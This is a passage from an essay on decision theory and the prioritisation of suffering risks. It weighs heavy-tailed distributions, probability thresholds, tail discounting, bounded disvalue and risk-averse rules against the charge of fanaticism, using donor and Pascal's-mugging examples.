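Baumann's six orders of magnitude give a rough estimate of σ. If 95% of outcomes fall within that range, σ is about 3.5, so the worst 1% of outcomes account for 88% of the suffering and the worst millionth for 11%. If the range covers 99.9% of outcomes, σ is only 2.1, and the worst millionth account for about 0.4%. But the tail could easily be much heavier if several independent factors multiply, because the squares of their σ values add up. Five factors, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten,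 give a σ of about 5.1, and the worst millionth then account for roughly two thirds of the suffering.

The choice of distribution matters as much as σ. In a Pareto distribution, the worst fraction a of outcomes accounts for a^(1 − 1/α) of the suffering. With an α of 1.1, the Gini coefficient is 0.83, almost the same as for a lognormal with a σ of 2, but the worst millionth of outcomes accounts for 29% of the suffering instead of 0.3%. Two researchers could therefore agree on the Gini coefficient and still disagree a hundredfold about how much of the suffering lies in the part of the tail that matters for the charge of fanaticism.

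Even if the worst millionth of catastrophes account for most of the suffering, the case for B may not depend on them. Suppose the suffering in option B's possible catastrophes follows a lognormal distribution with an average of 10²⁰ units, and the donation reduces the probability of each catastrophe by the same proportion. With a σ of 5, excluding the worst millionth removes 60% of B's value, which leaves B 400,000 times as good as A instead of a million times. After this exclusion, A and B would tie only if the worst millionth had accounted for 99.9999% of the suffering. That requires a σ of about 9.5, which means each standard deviation multiplies the suffering by about 13,000.

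A smaller lead is less secure. If the suffering would last about 100 centuries and B is nearly as likely to backfire as to help, B does only twice as much good as A. Excluding the worst millionth of outcomes lowers that to 1.9 times if σ is 3, and to 0.8 times if σ is 5. If B does L times as much good as A and the excluded outcomes account for a share s of B's good, B still does more good than A when L × (1 − s) is greater than 1. The larger L is, the more unsure a donor can be about the tail and still favor B.

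### A tail can be wide

In *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2020), Vinding argues that people are too quick to conclude from such figures that we should concentrate on a few scenarios. This doesn't follow, even if the worst outcomes hold most of the expected suffering.

Income in the United States has a fat tail, but in 2019 the top 1% of earners received only about 6% of all income, and the top 20% received about half. Wealth is more concentrated. In 2007 the top 1% owned 35%, the next 4% owned 27%, and the bottom 60% owned less than 5%. A lognormal distribution with a σ of about 1.9 reproduces all three wealth figures. If future suffering were as concentrated as American wealth, we could mostly ignore the mildest futures, but we would have to count well beyond the worst 1% to cover half of the total suffering.

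The top of a distribution can also contain many different things. The richest 1% of Americans number more than three million and made their money in many different industries. Word frequencies are even more unequal than wealth. In the Brown Corpus, a large sample of American English, "the" makes up about 7% of all words, and just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the text. Similarly, someone who tried to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not have a narrow focus.

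This variety protects the case for s-risk work against some mistakes. If 135 separate dangers supply half of the expected suffering, showing that one of them is impossible removes little of that suffering. But variety doesn't answer the charge of fanaticism, because the worst millionth of outcomes are just as improbable however varied they are.

Vinding adds that a broad strategy can do more good than a narrow one even when the tail is heavy. If σ is 2, the worst 3% of outcomes hold about 55% of the expected suffering. A narrow project that prevents 1% of the suffering in those outcomes lowers the total by 0.55%. A broad project that prevents 0.6% of the suffering in all outcomes does slightly better. Building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering might be such a project, since it could help against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of.

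Uncertainty strengthens this argument. Vinding compares a narrow focus to drawing one ticket out of a hundred in the hope that it is the longest. If we are mostly guessing, we will probably draw the wrong one. People also tend to act as if their favourite hypothesis were certain, which leads them towards a narrow focus.

DiGiovanni still thinks preventing the worst outcomes is more promising than removing the remaining suffering from typical futures. The two views are compatible, since a broad project can aim at many of the worst outcomes at once.

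### Betting on the world where effort matters most

The tail also affects which assumptions people work from. A donor can achieve more in some possible worlds than in others, and may therefore act as if one of those worlds were real even if it probably isn't. Baumann (2020), in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, lists many such bets, which fall into three groups:

- Large-world wagers assume that there will be very many sentient beings, for example because civilization spreads through space or because insects and small digital minds can suffer.
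- Bad-world wagers assume that the future will go badly by default, so that there is a great deal of suffering to prevent.
- Tractable-world wagers assume that people alive today can do a lot about it, perhaps because some values or institutions are about to become permanent.

Some of these wagers contradict each other. A future in which rival groups refuse to compromise contains more suffering to prevent, but people who want to prevent suffering will have less influence in it. Even when wagers are compatible, each added one makes it less likely that they all hold. If someone's plan needs a dozen independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is one in a trillion, though each bet may have looked reasonable when they accepted it.

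One proposed defence is a leverage penalty. Not everybody can affect a vast number of others, so a hypothesis on which you have a million times the usual influence should start out a million times less likely. The penalty then exactly cancels the extra influence. But it lowers only the starting probability, and strong evidence can overcome it. The donor could reasonably apply the full penalty to the mugger, who offers no evidence, and a smaller one to option B if there were good reasons to think that this century is unusually important.

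Baumann recommends only moderate updates on the basis of wagers, though wagers deserve more weight if very unlikely worst cases account for most of the expected suffering. He also warns against confusing a wager with a belief. A donor might prepare for a future of conflict because help would matter most there, but that reason is not evidence about how likely conflict is.

### When the expected value is undefined

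So far, we have treated expected suffering as a finite number that we can divide into shares. If the distribution's tail is heavy enough, expected suffering is not finite, so we can't divide it this way.

The Agnesi game, named after a curve known as the Witch of Agnesi, shows how this happens. It can result in any value v, positive or negative, with probability density

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

Large values are rare, but their probability falls too slowly to offset their size. Outcomes worth between 10 and 100 units add about 0.73 to the expected value, as do outcomes between 100 and 1,000 units and every further tenfold range. The positive half of the game therefore adds up to infinity and the negative half to minus infinity, so their sum is undefined even though every outcome is finite.

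In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the possible results contribute 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. These terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 1.04 if we take two positive terms for every negative one. We can get any other total by choosing a suitable order.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may resemble such a game. He imagines a time so distant that we can't predict anything specific about what happens after it. By then, life might have spread to many places, which the expansion of the universe would eventually carry so far apart that a disaster in one couldn't reach another. If each cluster of life is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, the total amount of life has an extremely heavy tail. Since that life might be happy or miserable, the value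 of the future has such a tail in both directions. Wilkinson calls a simplified version of this scenario the Aquila game.

Physics may rule out such growth, but we would have to be certain that it does, because even a tiny probability of the Aquila game makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Expected value theory then can't rank any two options, so the donor couldn't use it to compare A with B. We couldn't even use it to show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals are equally good when they have exactly the same effect on the future.

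For a donor who counts only suffering, the tail extends in one direction, so expected suffering is infinite whatever they do. Under ordinary arithmetic, A and B are then equal, because subtracting a finite amount from infinity still leaves infinity.

Wilkinson's solution, which he calls Invariant Value Theory, ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes the same small probability from each end. The remaining outcomes have an ordinary expected value, and the option's value is the limit of that expected value as the removed probability shrinks to zero. A game symmetric around zero gets the value zero, as it intuitively should. An extended version of the theory compares two options by matching their outcomes one by one and applying the same procedure to the differences.

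One consequence is that even a slight increase in the probability that the far future is good outweighs any finite benefit in the present. So if option B shifts the far future even slightly away from misery, it beats A no matter how many people A would help, and B's break-even probability is zero, as it was on a lexical view. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has the same consequence. He leaves open whether more realistic models of the future would be too complicated even for his theory. He also notes that the theory violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them is better.

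### Do infinite numbers help?

In standard mathematics, half of infinity is still infinity, so options with infinite expected values all look alike. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, offers a different repair by replacing the single infinity with the hyperreals, which include many infinite numbers of different sizes. The basic one, ω, corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on. The number ω + 1 is slightly larger than ω, and ω/2 is half the size of ω.

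Ord applies this to the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Its standard expected value is infinite, as is that of a 50% chance to play it. In Ord's system, the gamble is worth about log₂(ω), and a probability p of playing it is worth p times as much. The system gives the Agnesi game an expected value of zero.

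This lets the donor who counts only suffering again tell more effective work from less effective work. Suppose a catastrophe would be a St Petersburg gamble with suffering as the payoff. Lowering its probability by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 10⁻⁸ × log₂(ω), which is infinite but smaller than the value of preventing it for certain.

It makes the charge of fanaticism harder to answer, though. Because 10⁻⁸ × log₂(ω) is larger than any finite number, B beats A no matter how much A achieves. A mugger's offer of a 10⁻³⁰ chance of preventing the same catastrophe also beats A, but loses to B. The mugger can then beat B by promising to prevent ω units of suffering, because any positive chance of ω is worth more than log₂(ω). Ord acknowledges that the theory is fanatical, and guesses that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand of us.

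The numbers also depend on choices that seem arbitrary. If we add up the St Petersburg gamble coin toss by coin toss, its value is ω instead of log₂(ω). And someone who pays an infinite price for the gamble is sure to regret it, since the prize is always finite.

Ord notes that distributions of this kind are very sensitive to their most distant tails. If suffering follows the negative half of the Agnesi game, the expected amount is infinite, but it falls to about 73 units if physics limits suffering to 10¹⁰⁰ units. Even with that limit, the worst millionth of outcomes account for about 95% of the expected amount.

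Anyone who uses Wilkinson's model to rank B above A therefore relies on the least likely outcomes, including the possibility that our present understanding of physical limits is wrong. The donor's original argument doesn't need those outcomes, because B also ranks above A with a finite stake of 10²⁰ units. But the donor can't leave them out under expected value theory. Leaving them out requires a different decision rule, one that ignores very small probabilities or limits how bad an outcome can be.

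## What changes if small probabilities are ignored or disvalue is capped

The simplest way to ignore small probabilities is to set a threshold and treat every probability below it as zero. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. The donor drops outcomes with probabilities below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and then compares expected values.

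The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that in cases such as Pascal's mugging, people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason, so we should ignore very small probabilities however much is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith claims only that we may ignore them. If Monton is right, a threshold could show that funding B is irrational. On Smith's view, one donor can reasonably count a chance of 10⁻⁸ while another reasonably ignores it.

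### The outcome or the difference?

Suppose the threshold is one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe in option B is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. If the rule applies to that probability, it excludes C, but B keeps its 10¹² expected units and still beats A by a factor of a million. If the rule applies to the probability of making a difference, it also excludes B, because 10⁻⁸ is a hundredth of the threshold. The donor should then choose A, but the same rule implies that there is no point in fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive.

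*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports several proposed thresholds below which probabilities could be ignored. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, about half the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

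| Threshold | B, judged by the outcome (10⁻²) | B, judged by the difference (10⁻⁸) | C (10⁻³⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 10⁻⁴ | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet: 7 × 10⁻⁶ | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| One in a million: 10⁻⁶ | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Monton: 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Counts | Counts | Ignored |

Monton's threshold never changes the choice between A and B, because expected value already favours A once the difference probability falls below 10⁻¹⁴, which is 20 times the threshold. The threshold also wouldn't have stopped Pascal's descendant from buying the stranger a pint, since he gave the story about the brewery a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, twice the threshold.

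In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) gives a reason to look at the probability of the outcome, not the probability that our own action changes it. When you decide whether to vote, your candidate already has a middling chance of winning, and your vote raises it slightly. The probability seems tiny only because we are thinking about our own contribution, whereas Tarsney says we should care about how things turn out. By that reasoning, B slightly changes a 1% risk, and there is no tiny probability to ignore.

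But Tarsney also thinks that people who refuse to give up a sure good for a tiny probability will feel the same about giving it up for a tiny change in a moderate probability. Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold wouldn't satisfy these critics, because it still allows the second trade.

### Is the far future too unlikely to matter?

Kosonen concludes that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. This conclusion appears in both the thesis and a later working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). It applies only partly to s-risks, because the examples are mostly about extinction.

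Kosonen argues that the catastrophes themselves are not too unlikely to count, since most estimates of extinction risk are far above any reasonable threshold. The rough estimates for s-risks, from 0.03% to 5%, are also well above one in a million. A defender of s-risk work needs to show only that the chance of some kind of s-risk exceeds the threshold. This is still a stricter test than expected value, under which B beats A until the outcome probability falls to one in 100 million.

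Some work against extinction can be justified without counting space settlement or digital minds, although a critic might say the future looks too small without them. Kosonen calculates how long humanity would have to last on Earth, with 11 billion people alive at any time, for a $10,000 donation to do more good than saving 2.5 people from malaria. Humanity would have to last an expected 265 years for a donation to AI safety, about 900,000 years for pandemic prevention, and about 600 million years for asteroid detection.

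S-risks depend much more on such technologies. An s-risk confined to Earth is conceivable. If ten billion people suffered severely for a million years, the total would be 10¹⁶ units, and a 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing that would do 100 times as much good as A. But the defender would then need a reason to expect such misery to last that long on one planet. Otherwise, they must show that space settlement or vast numbers of digital minds are likely enough to pass the threshold. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen, since we know of no physical law that rules them out.

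### When everyone ignores their own small chance

The greatest threat to B comes from a version that Kosonen calls Baseline State Discounting, which applies the threshold to the difference an option makes compared with doing nothing. It divides the possibilities into three states:

- The catastrophe happens whatever the donor does (0.999999%).
- The donation prevents it (0.000001%).
- No catastrophe was coming anyway (99%).

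The middle state has a probability below one in a million, so the donor ignores it. B is then at best marginally better than keeping the money, and A is the better choice.

Kosonen's main reply uses a case like that of the 8 billion people who each ignore a one-in-a-million risk. If many asteroid defence systems each have a tiny chance of success, and every operator ignores their own, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, the operators have to consider their chances together. But then donors to far-future causes may do the same. A hundred donations to option B would have a combined chance of one in a million, just large enough not to be ignored.

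Kosonen concludes that this version of the rule is either implausible or harmless to longtermism. The critic can resist this conclusion by letting only some people pool their chances, such as the operators, who all face the same asteroid. But the group's boundaries are still vague, and the more people it includes, the fewer probabilities anyone can ignore.

Kosonen's conclusion also depends on how well we can predict the far future. Tarsney (2023) modeled this problem and reached mixed results. The case for longtermism looked robust for people who simply maximize expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but a threshold excludes those probabilities.

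### A hundred small pathways

As with the poisoned pills, a threshold gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are 100 separate pathways to an s-risk, each with a probability of 10⁻⁷. Each is below one in a million, so a donor who considers them separately ignores them all. Their combined probability, however, is about 10⁻⁵, which is above the threshold. If B lowers that total by one part in a million and 10²⁰ units are at stake, it prevents 10⁹ units in expectation, a thousand times as many as A. Yet the donor would count B as worthless if the pathways were listed separately.

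The critic can use the same trick, dividing the 1% risk in the original example into 100,000 slightly different catastrophes with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each. Kosonen points out that we can make any outcome negligible this way, for example by asking how likely it is that an asteroid wipes us out between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055.

We could instead treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. But extinction on a Tuesday differs slightly in value from extinction on a Wednesday, so we would have to count the two separately. The probability of extinction on any given date might then fall below the threshold, even if extinction were almost certain.

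Whether a probability is small enough to ignore also depends on the period it covers. Thorstad distinguishes the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk over many periods. If the chance of an s-risk beginning is one in a billion per century, a donor who considers each century separately will ignore it, but the cumulative chance over ten million centuries is about 1%.

One remedy, suggested by Pruss (2022), is to apply the rule to whole policies, so that repeated choices, such as a lifetime of car journeys, are judged together. This would not quite be enough to stop B from being ignored for a single donor. Someone who gave the same amount every year for forty years would have a 4 × 10⁻⁷ chance of making the difference, still less than one in a million.

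Grouping can also make a project look better than it is. Suppose a donation to B has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. For 200 such donations, the combined chance is about 1.02 in a million of preventing a catastrophe and 0.98 in a million of causing one. Someone using a one-in-a-million threshold would count the first and ignore the second, making B look about 25 times better than it is. So a defender who relies on pooled chances should also pool the chances of harm, and count both even if one falls just below the threshold.

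The rule can even favour an option that is plainly worse. In a simplified version of Kosonen's example, humanity will last a billion years without a space programme, and the threshold is just above 2%. Programme 1 has a 3% chance of extending this to two billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. Programme 2 has a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion. The programmes differ only in one event, with a probability of 1%, in which the first gives humanity five billion years and the second gives it two billion. But if we compare each programme with doing nothing, we ignore the five-billion-year result both times, and the second programme seems better because it has a higher chance of two billion years.

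Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that ignoring a possibility affects every choice to which it is relevant. Someone who treats its probability as zero won't bet on it at any odds.

### Where to draw the line

The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of 200 billion. The Center for Reducing Suffering says any choice between a million, a billion and a trillion feels somewhat arbitrary. Buffon and Condorcet looked at the risks people ignore in daily life, but people ignore those risks partly because the stakes are limited and constant worry is tiring. Neither reason helps a donor decide what to do about 10²⁰ person-years of suffering.

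Monton thinks reasonable people can have different thresholds. If so, the rule doesn't settle whether to fund B, because a donor with a threshold of one in a billion can fund it even on the stricter test, and a donor with a threshold of one in ten million can refuse.

A sharp threshold also leaves fanaticism in place just above it. Suppose a mugger persuades the donor that a promise has a 1.1-in-a-million chance of being true. If badness has no limit, the mugger can outweigh any sure relief with a large enough finite promise. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set a threshold that excludes every objectionable long shot and nothing else, though they suggest that a vague threshold might lessen the problem.

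### Ignoring the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. We rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignore the worst millionth and the best millionth of the probability, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome into finer versions makes no difference, because those versions keep its place in the ranking. This solves the grouping problem for the hundred pathways. If they are the worst possible outcomes, they take up the worst 10⁻⁵ of the probability, and we ignore only a tenth of that.

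In the original example, the catastrophe fills the worst 1% of the ranking. Cutting off the worst millionth removes very little of it, and a reduction of 10⁻⁸ still counts in full. This version therefore does not rule out B, even though the donor's chance of making the difference is far below the threshold.

B loses more of its value if catastrophes differ greatly in size. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the worst millionth of all futures is the worst ten-thousandth of the futures in which it happens. If its size is lognormally distributed, that worst part contains about 24% of the expected suffering when σ is 3 and about 90% when σ is 5. Even with a σ of 5, B would keep at least a tenth of its value and beat A by a factor of at least 100,000.

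This rule is less likely to exclude extinction than s-risks. Kosonen argues that extinction lies near the middle of the ranking, because there are non-negligible chances of both better and worse futures, so we would count it even if it were very improbable. S-risks lie at the bottom. A defender therefore has to show that the outcomes the argument depends on, together with everything worse, have a total probability above the threshold. Showing that milder s-risks are likely would not be enough if the argument relies on the suffering in the rarest ones.

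Tail discounting defeats the mugger if the 10⁴² units would exist only in the remote case that he is telling the truth. But suppose the donor already thinks there is a 50% chance that a distant universe contains 10⁴² units of suffering, and thinks the mugger has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending it. A universe with the suffering and one without it are both outside the tails, so the donor has to count the tiny change in probability, and C is worth 10¹² units again. Tarsney shows that tail discounting can be as fanatical as expected value theory in cases like this. We could discount the tails of the difference each option makes, instead of the tails of the outcomes, but that would remove B as well as C.

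### Putting a ceiling on badness

A different approach keeps every probability and limits how bad an outcome can be. Let S be the amount of suffering in person-years, and let its disvalue be

D(S) = 1 − exp(−S/k).

Disvalue never reaches 1, however much suffering there is, and the constant k determines how quickly it approaches 1. When S is much smaller than k, disvalue is almost proportional to suffering, at about S/k. It is about 0.63 when S equals k and more than 0.99 when S is five times k.

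Option A prevents 10⁶ units for certain, so it is worth about 10⁶/k. If k is far below 10²⁰, the catastrophe in B is almost as bad as anything can be, and a 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing it is worth about 10⁻⁸. B beats A when

10⁻⁸ > 10⁶/k, or k > 10¹⁴ units.

The same calculation for C gives 10⁻³⁰ > 10⁶/k, or k > 10³⁶ units.

| k | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
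| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ | A |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ | A and B tie |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ | B |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻³⁰ | B |
| 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻³⁹ | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻³³ | B, just ahead of C |

S-risks can therefore still take priority under a ceiling. For any k between 10¹⁴ and 10³⁶, the donor should choose B over A and A over the mugging. The ceiling also separates B from C without needing a probability threshold.

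A cap does stop the donor from strengthening the case for B by assuming a larger catastrophe. When k is 10¹⁷, a catastrophe of 10⁴⁰ units is hardly worse than one of 10²⁰, and weighting intense suffering heavily adds almost nothing. Only a higher probability of making the difference still strengthens the case. B comes out ahead only if k exceeds 10⁶ divided by that probability. If B has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its net effect on the probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and k has to exceed 5 × 10¹⁵.

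### How high should the ceiling be?

Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utilities to have limits. But the axioms don't determine how high the limits should be. Choosing k because it gives the desired answer about muggers would be circular, and would still leave a range of 22 orders of magnitude.

A better approach is to ask how much less one person's suffering should matter because others have suffered before. After S units of suffering, each further unit counts exp(−S/k) times as much as the first. All human suffering to date is at most about 10¹³ units, so if k is 10¹⁴, the suffering of a person today counts up to 10% less than that of the first human who ever suffered. Someone who finds that unfair and will accept a reduction of at most 1% needs a k of 10¹⁵ or more. With k that large, B does at least ten times as much good as A.

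Counting animal suffering strengthens the case for a higher ceiling. Suppose animals have added 10¹⁶ units of suffering over the history of life. With a k of 10¹⁴, a unit of suffering today would count only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as much as the first. Relieving anyone's pain would then be pointless, so a critic who wants a ceiling low enough to defeat B has to leave past suffering out of S.

They could do so by counting only suffering that people can still affect. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that events in remote galaxies could make our efforts trivial, and one might say the same about events in the remote past. But two equally bad worlds can then get different values, depending on how much of their suffering is beyond anyone's control.

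If past suffering does count, its effect on the donor's choice depends on the formula. With the exponential formula, a known amount S₀ of past suffering multiplies the values of A, B and C by the same factor, exp(−S₀/k), so their order stays the same. With another bounded formula, D(S) = S/(S + k), B beats A when S₀ + k exceeds 10¹⁴, provided the catastrophe is much larger than both S₀ and k. More past suffering therefore favours B, and if S₀ is 10¹⁵, B beats A however low k is.

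Even when value is capped, uncertainty about the past can make tiny probabilities matter again. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a long, happy history, whose historians can't quite rule out that their predecessors hid past horrors. If the history really was happy, total value is already near the upper limit, so further help adds little. An option that helps a few people only if the horrors happened may therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if they didn't.

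The same can happen with suffering. Suppose a donor is almost certain that the universe already contains suffering equal to 100 times k, but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it contains almost none. Preventing one unit of suffering in the improbable case is then worth far more than preventing a million units in the probable one. A tiny probability would therefore determine where the donor's money goes, even though the rule was supposed to reduce the influence of such probabilities.

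### The next billion victims

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a ceiling on badness, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad. Kosonen illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Under one option, heads creates many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. Under the other, heads creates vastly more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. Under such a ceiling, the second option can be better if the unhappy lives in the first already bring badness close to the limit, because the extra lollipop then outweighs all the additional misery.

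A ceiling on disvalue also favors reckless gambles when every option is terrible. Suppose k is 10¹⁷ and a government must choose between a sure 10¹⁸ units of suffering and a gamble with a 99.99% chance of 10²⁰ units and a 0.01% chance of none. The sure option has a disvalue of about 0.99995 and the gamble 0.9999, so the ceiling favors the gamble, even though its expected suffering is about 100 times as great. Someone who worries about s-risks may find this harder to accept than paying a mugger, since good decisions would matter most in these situations.

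The ceiling would also change what kind of work to fund. With the same k, reducing a catastrophe from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁹ person-years of severe suffering would count for less than sparing one person a single year of suffering in a world with no other suffering, because both catastrophes are so close to the ceiling. A donor who accepts this ceiling can still prioritize preventing s-risks, but has almost no reason to make the worst ones milder.

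## What changes under risk-averse decision rules

A ceiling on badness encourages gambling when every option is terrible. Many people have the opposite instinct and become more careful the worse things could get. Whether this caution supports work on s-risks depends on what the donor wants to avoid. Duffy (2023), in *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates three attitudes:

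- Avoiding the worst: we give extra weight to preventing the worst states of the world, or to making them less bad.
- Difference-making risk aversion: we dislike the chance that our own action achieves nothing or does harm.
- Ambiguity aversion: we are wary of actions when we don't know how probable their results are.

Suppose you can choose between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 900. The first option saves 9.9 people in expectation and the second saves 9. Someone who wants to avoid the worst may still take the gamble, because 900 deaths would be so terrible. Someone who wants to make a difference will choose the first option, because the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

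### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule for the first attitude, called risk-weighted expected utility. We rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. We start with v₁, since we are sure to get at least that much. Then we add each further improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely we are to get it:

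v₁ + r(q₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(q₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

Here q₂ is the probability of getting v₂ or better, and q₃ is the probability of getting v₃ or better. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) uses r(q) = q² as an example of a cautious attitude, in which improvements count for less the more unlikely they are.

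Suppose a health programme has a 50% chance of preventing 2 units of suffering, a 40% chance of preventing 5 and a 10% chance of preventing 10. It is sure to prevent at least 2, with a 50% chance of preventing at least 3 more and a 10% chance of preventing another 5 beyond those. Its expected value is 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 4. With r(q) = q², its value is 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 2.8.

Now suppose the worst possible future has a probability of 1%. The 99% chance of something better gets a weight of 0.99², or 98.01%, which leaves 1.99% for the worst future, almost twice its probability. A 1% chance of the best possible future gets a weight of only 0.01², or 0.01%. So if the best future is as good as the worst is bad, the worst counts 199 times as much.

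A donation changes these probabilities only slightly. If the worst future has probability p, lowering p by a small amount d reduces that future's weight by about 2(1 − p) × d. At 1%, that is 1.98 × d, so option B is worth 1.98 × 10¹² units instead of 10¹². Option D adds 10⁻⁸ to the probability of a future with 10²⁰ years of bliss. If that future already has a 1% chance, the donation raises its weight by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so D is worth 2 × 10¹⁰ units instead of 10¹². B and D have the same expected value, but under this rule B is worth 99 times as much.

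This gives the donor a reason to prefer preventing s-risks to creating a utopia, even if a year of suffering and a year of bliss matter equally. It strengthens the case for B over A much less. Option A prevents 10⁶ units however the future turns out, so its value doesn't change, and B's lead only doubles. Option C, the mugging, gains as much as B does. If the 10⁴² units would exist only in the remote case that the stranger is telling the truth, preventing them is worth 2 × 10¹² units, slightly more than B.

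Greater risk aversion would not help B much either. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that people can reasonably give the worse half of the possible outcomes up to about five times as much weight as the better half. If r is a power of q, the exponent at this limit is about 2.6, and B's lead over A grows by a factor of about 2.5. The rule can even lower B's value if an s-risk is likely. At p = 90%, the factor 2(1 − p) is 0.2, so B is worth a fifth of its expected value.

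A donor therefore cannot answer the charge of fanaticism by appealing to the aim of avoiding the worst. That aim makes the donor slightly more willing to act on tiny probabilities, since B now breaks even with A if the probability of making a difference is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁴.

### Extra weight for failure

The result is very different if we apply the same function to the difference the donor makes. B has a 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing 10²⁰ units and otherwise changes nothing, so its value is (10⁻⁸)² × 10²⁰ = 10⁴ units, a hundredth of what A prevents.

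| Option | Expected value | Avoiding the worst, r(q) = q² | Making a difference, r(q) = q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure relief | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| B: work against s-risks | 10¹² | 1.98 × 10¹² | 10⁴ |
| C: the mugging | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| D: work towards bliss | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |

A donor who cares about making a difference has no reason to prefer B to D, because both have the same small chance of success. They have a strong reason to turn down the mugger, but the mugger can still persuade them by promising more than 10⁶⁶ units, because squaring a tiny probability never makes it zero. To turn down every long shot, the donor would need a function that gives small probabilities no weight, which amounts to a threshold. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that avoiding recklessness tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion.

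B loses to A by less than this suggests. If B's probability of making a difference were 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁸, the two would tie. They would also tie if 100 donors evaluated their gifts together, because the group's chance of success would be 10⁻⁶ and its gifts to B would be worth 10⁸ units, the same as 100 donations to A. For 10,000 donors, B is 100 times as good as A. So a donor who would choose A when considering only their own gift can choose B when considering the group's combined effect.

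The possibility of harm is a more serious problem for B. This rule roughly doubles a chance h of causing 10²⁰ units of suffering, but squares an equal chance of preventing them. B becomes worse than doing nothing if h exceeds 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is one 200-millionth of its chance of preventing the catastrophe. Nobody could rule out a risk of that size for any project that tries to shape the distant future.

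### Duffy's models

Duffy applied several such rules to real and hypothetical charities. The projects included malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns to free hens from cages, two ways of improving the lives of farmed shrimp, and efforts to reduce the risk of extinction and other catastrophes. The catastrophe efforts had a "conservative" version and a "risky" version, which had a higher expected effect but was less likely to work and more likely to backfire. Each version came in two forms, with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

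To model avoiding the worst, Duffy applied Buchak's rule to eight possible states of the world, which combine whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Duffy modelled difference-making in three ways. The first, developed with Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's rule to the change an action brings about. The second gives harms extra weight in proportion to their size. The third counts a reduction in risk as an achievement even if no catastrophe was coming, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that reduction.

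The table shows some of the results per $1,000 spent, as powers of ten. A score of 3 means about 1,000 units of benefit, and −3 means the same amount of harm. In the expected-value column, one unit is a year of healthy human life or its equivalent. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, with strong ambiguity aversion | Making a difference, moderate aversion | Reducing risk, with strong ambiguity aversion |
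|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky catastrophe work, long effects | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −5.1 |
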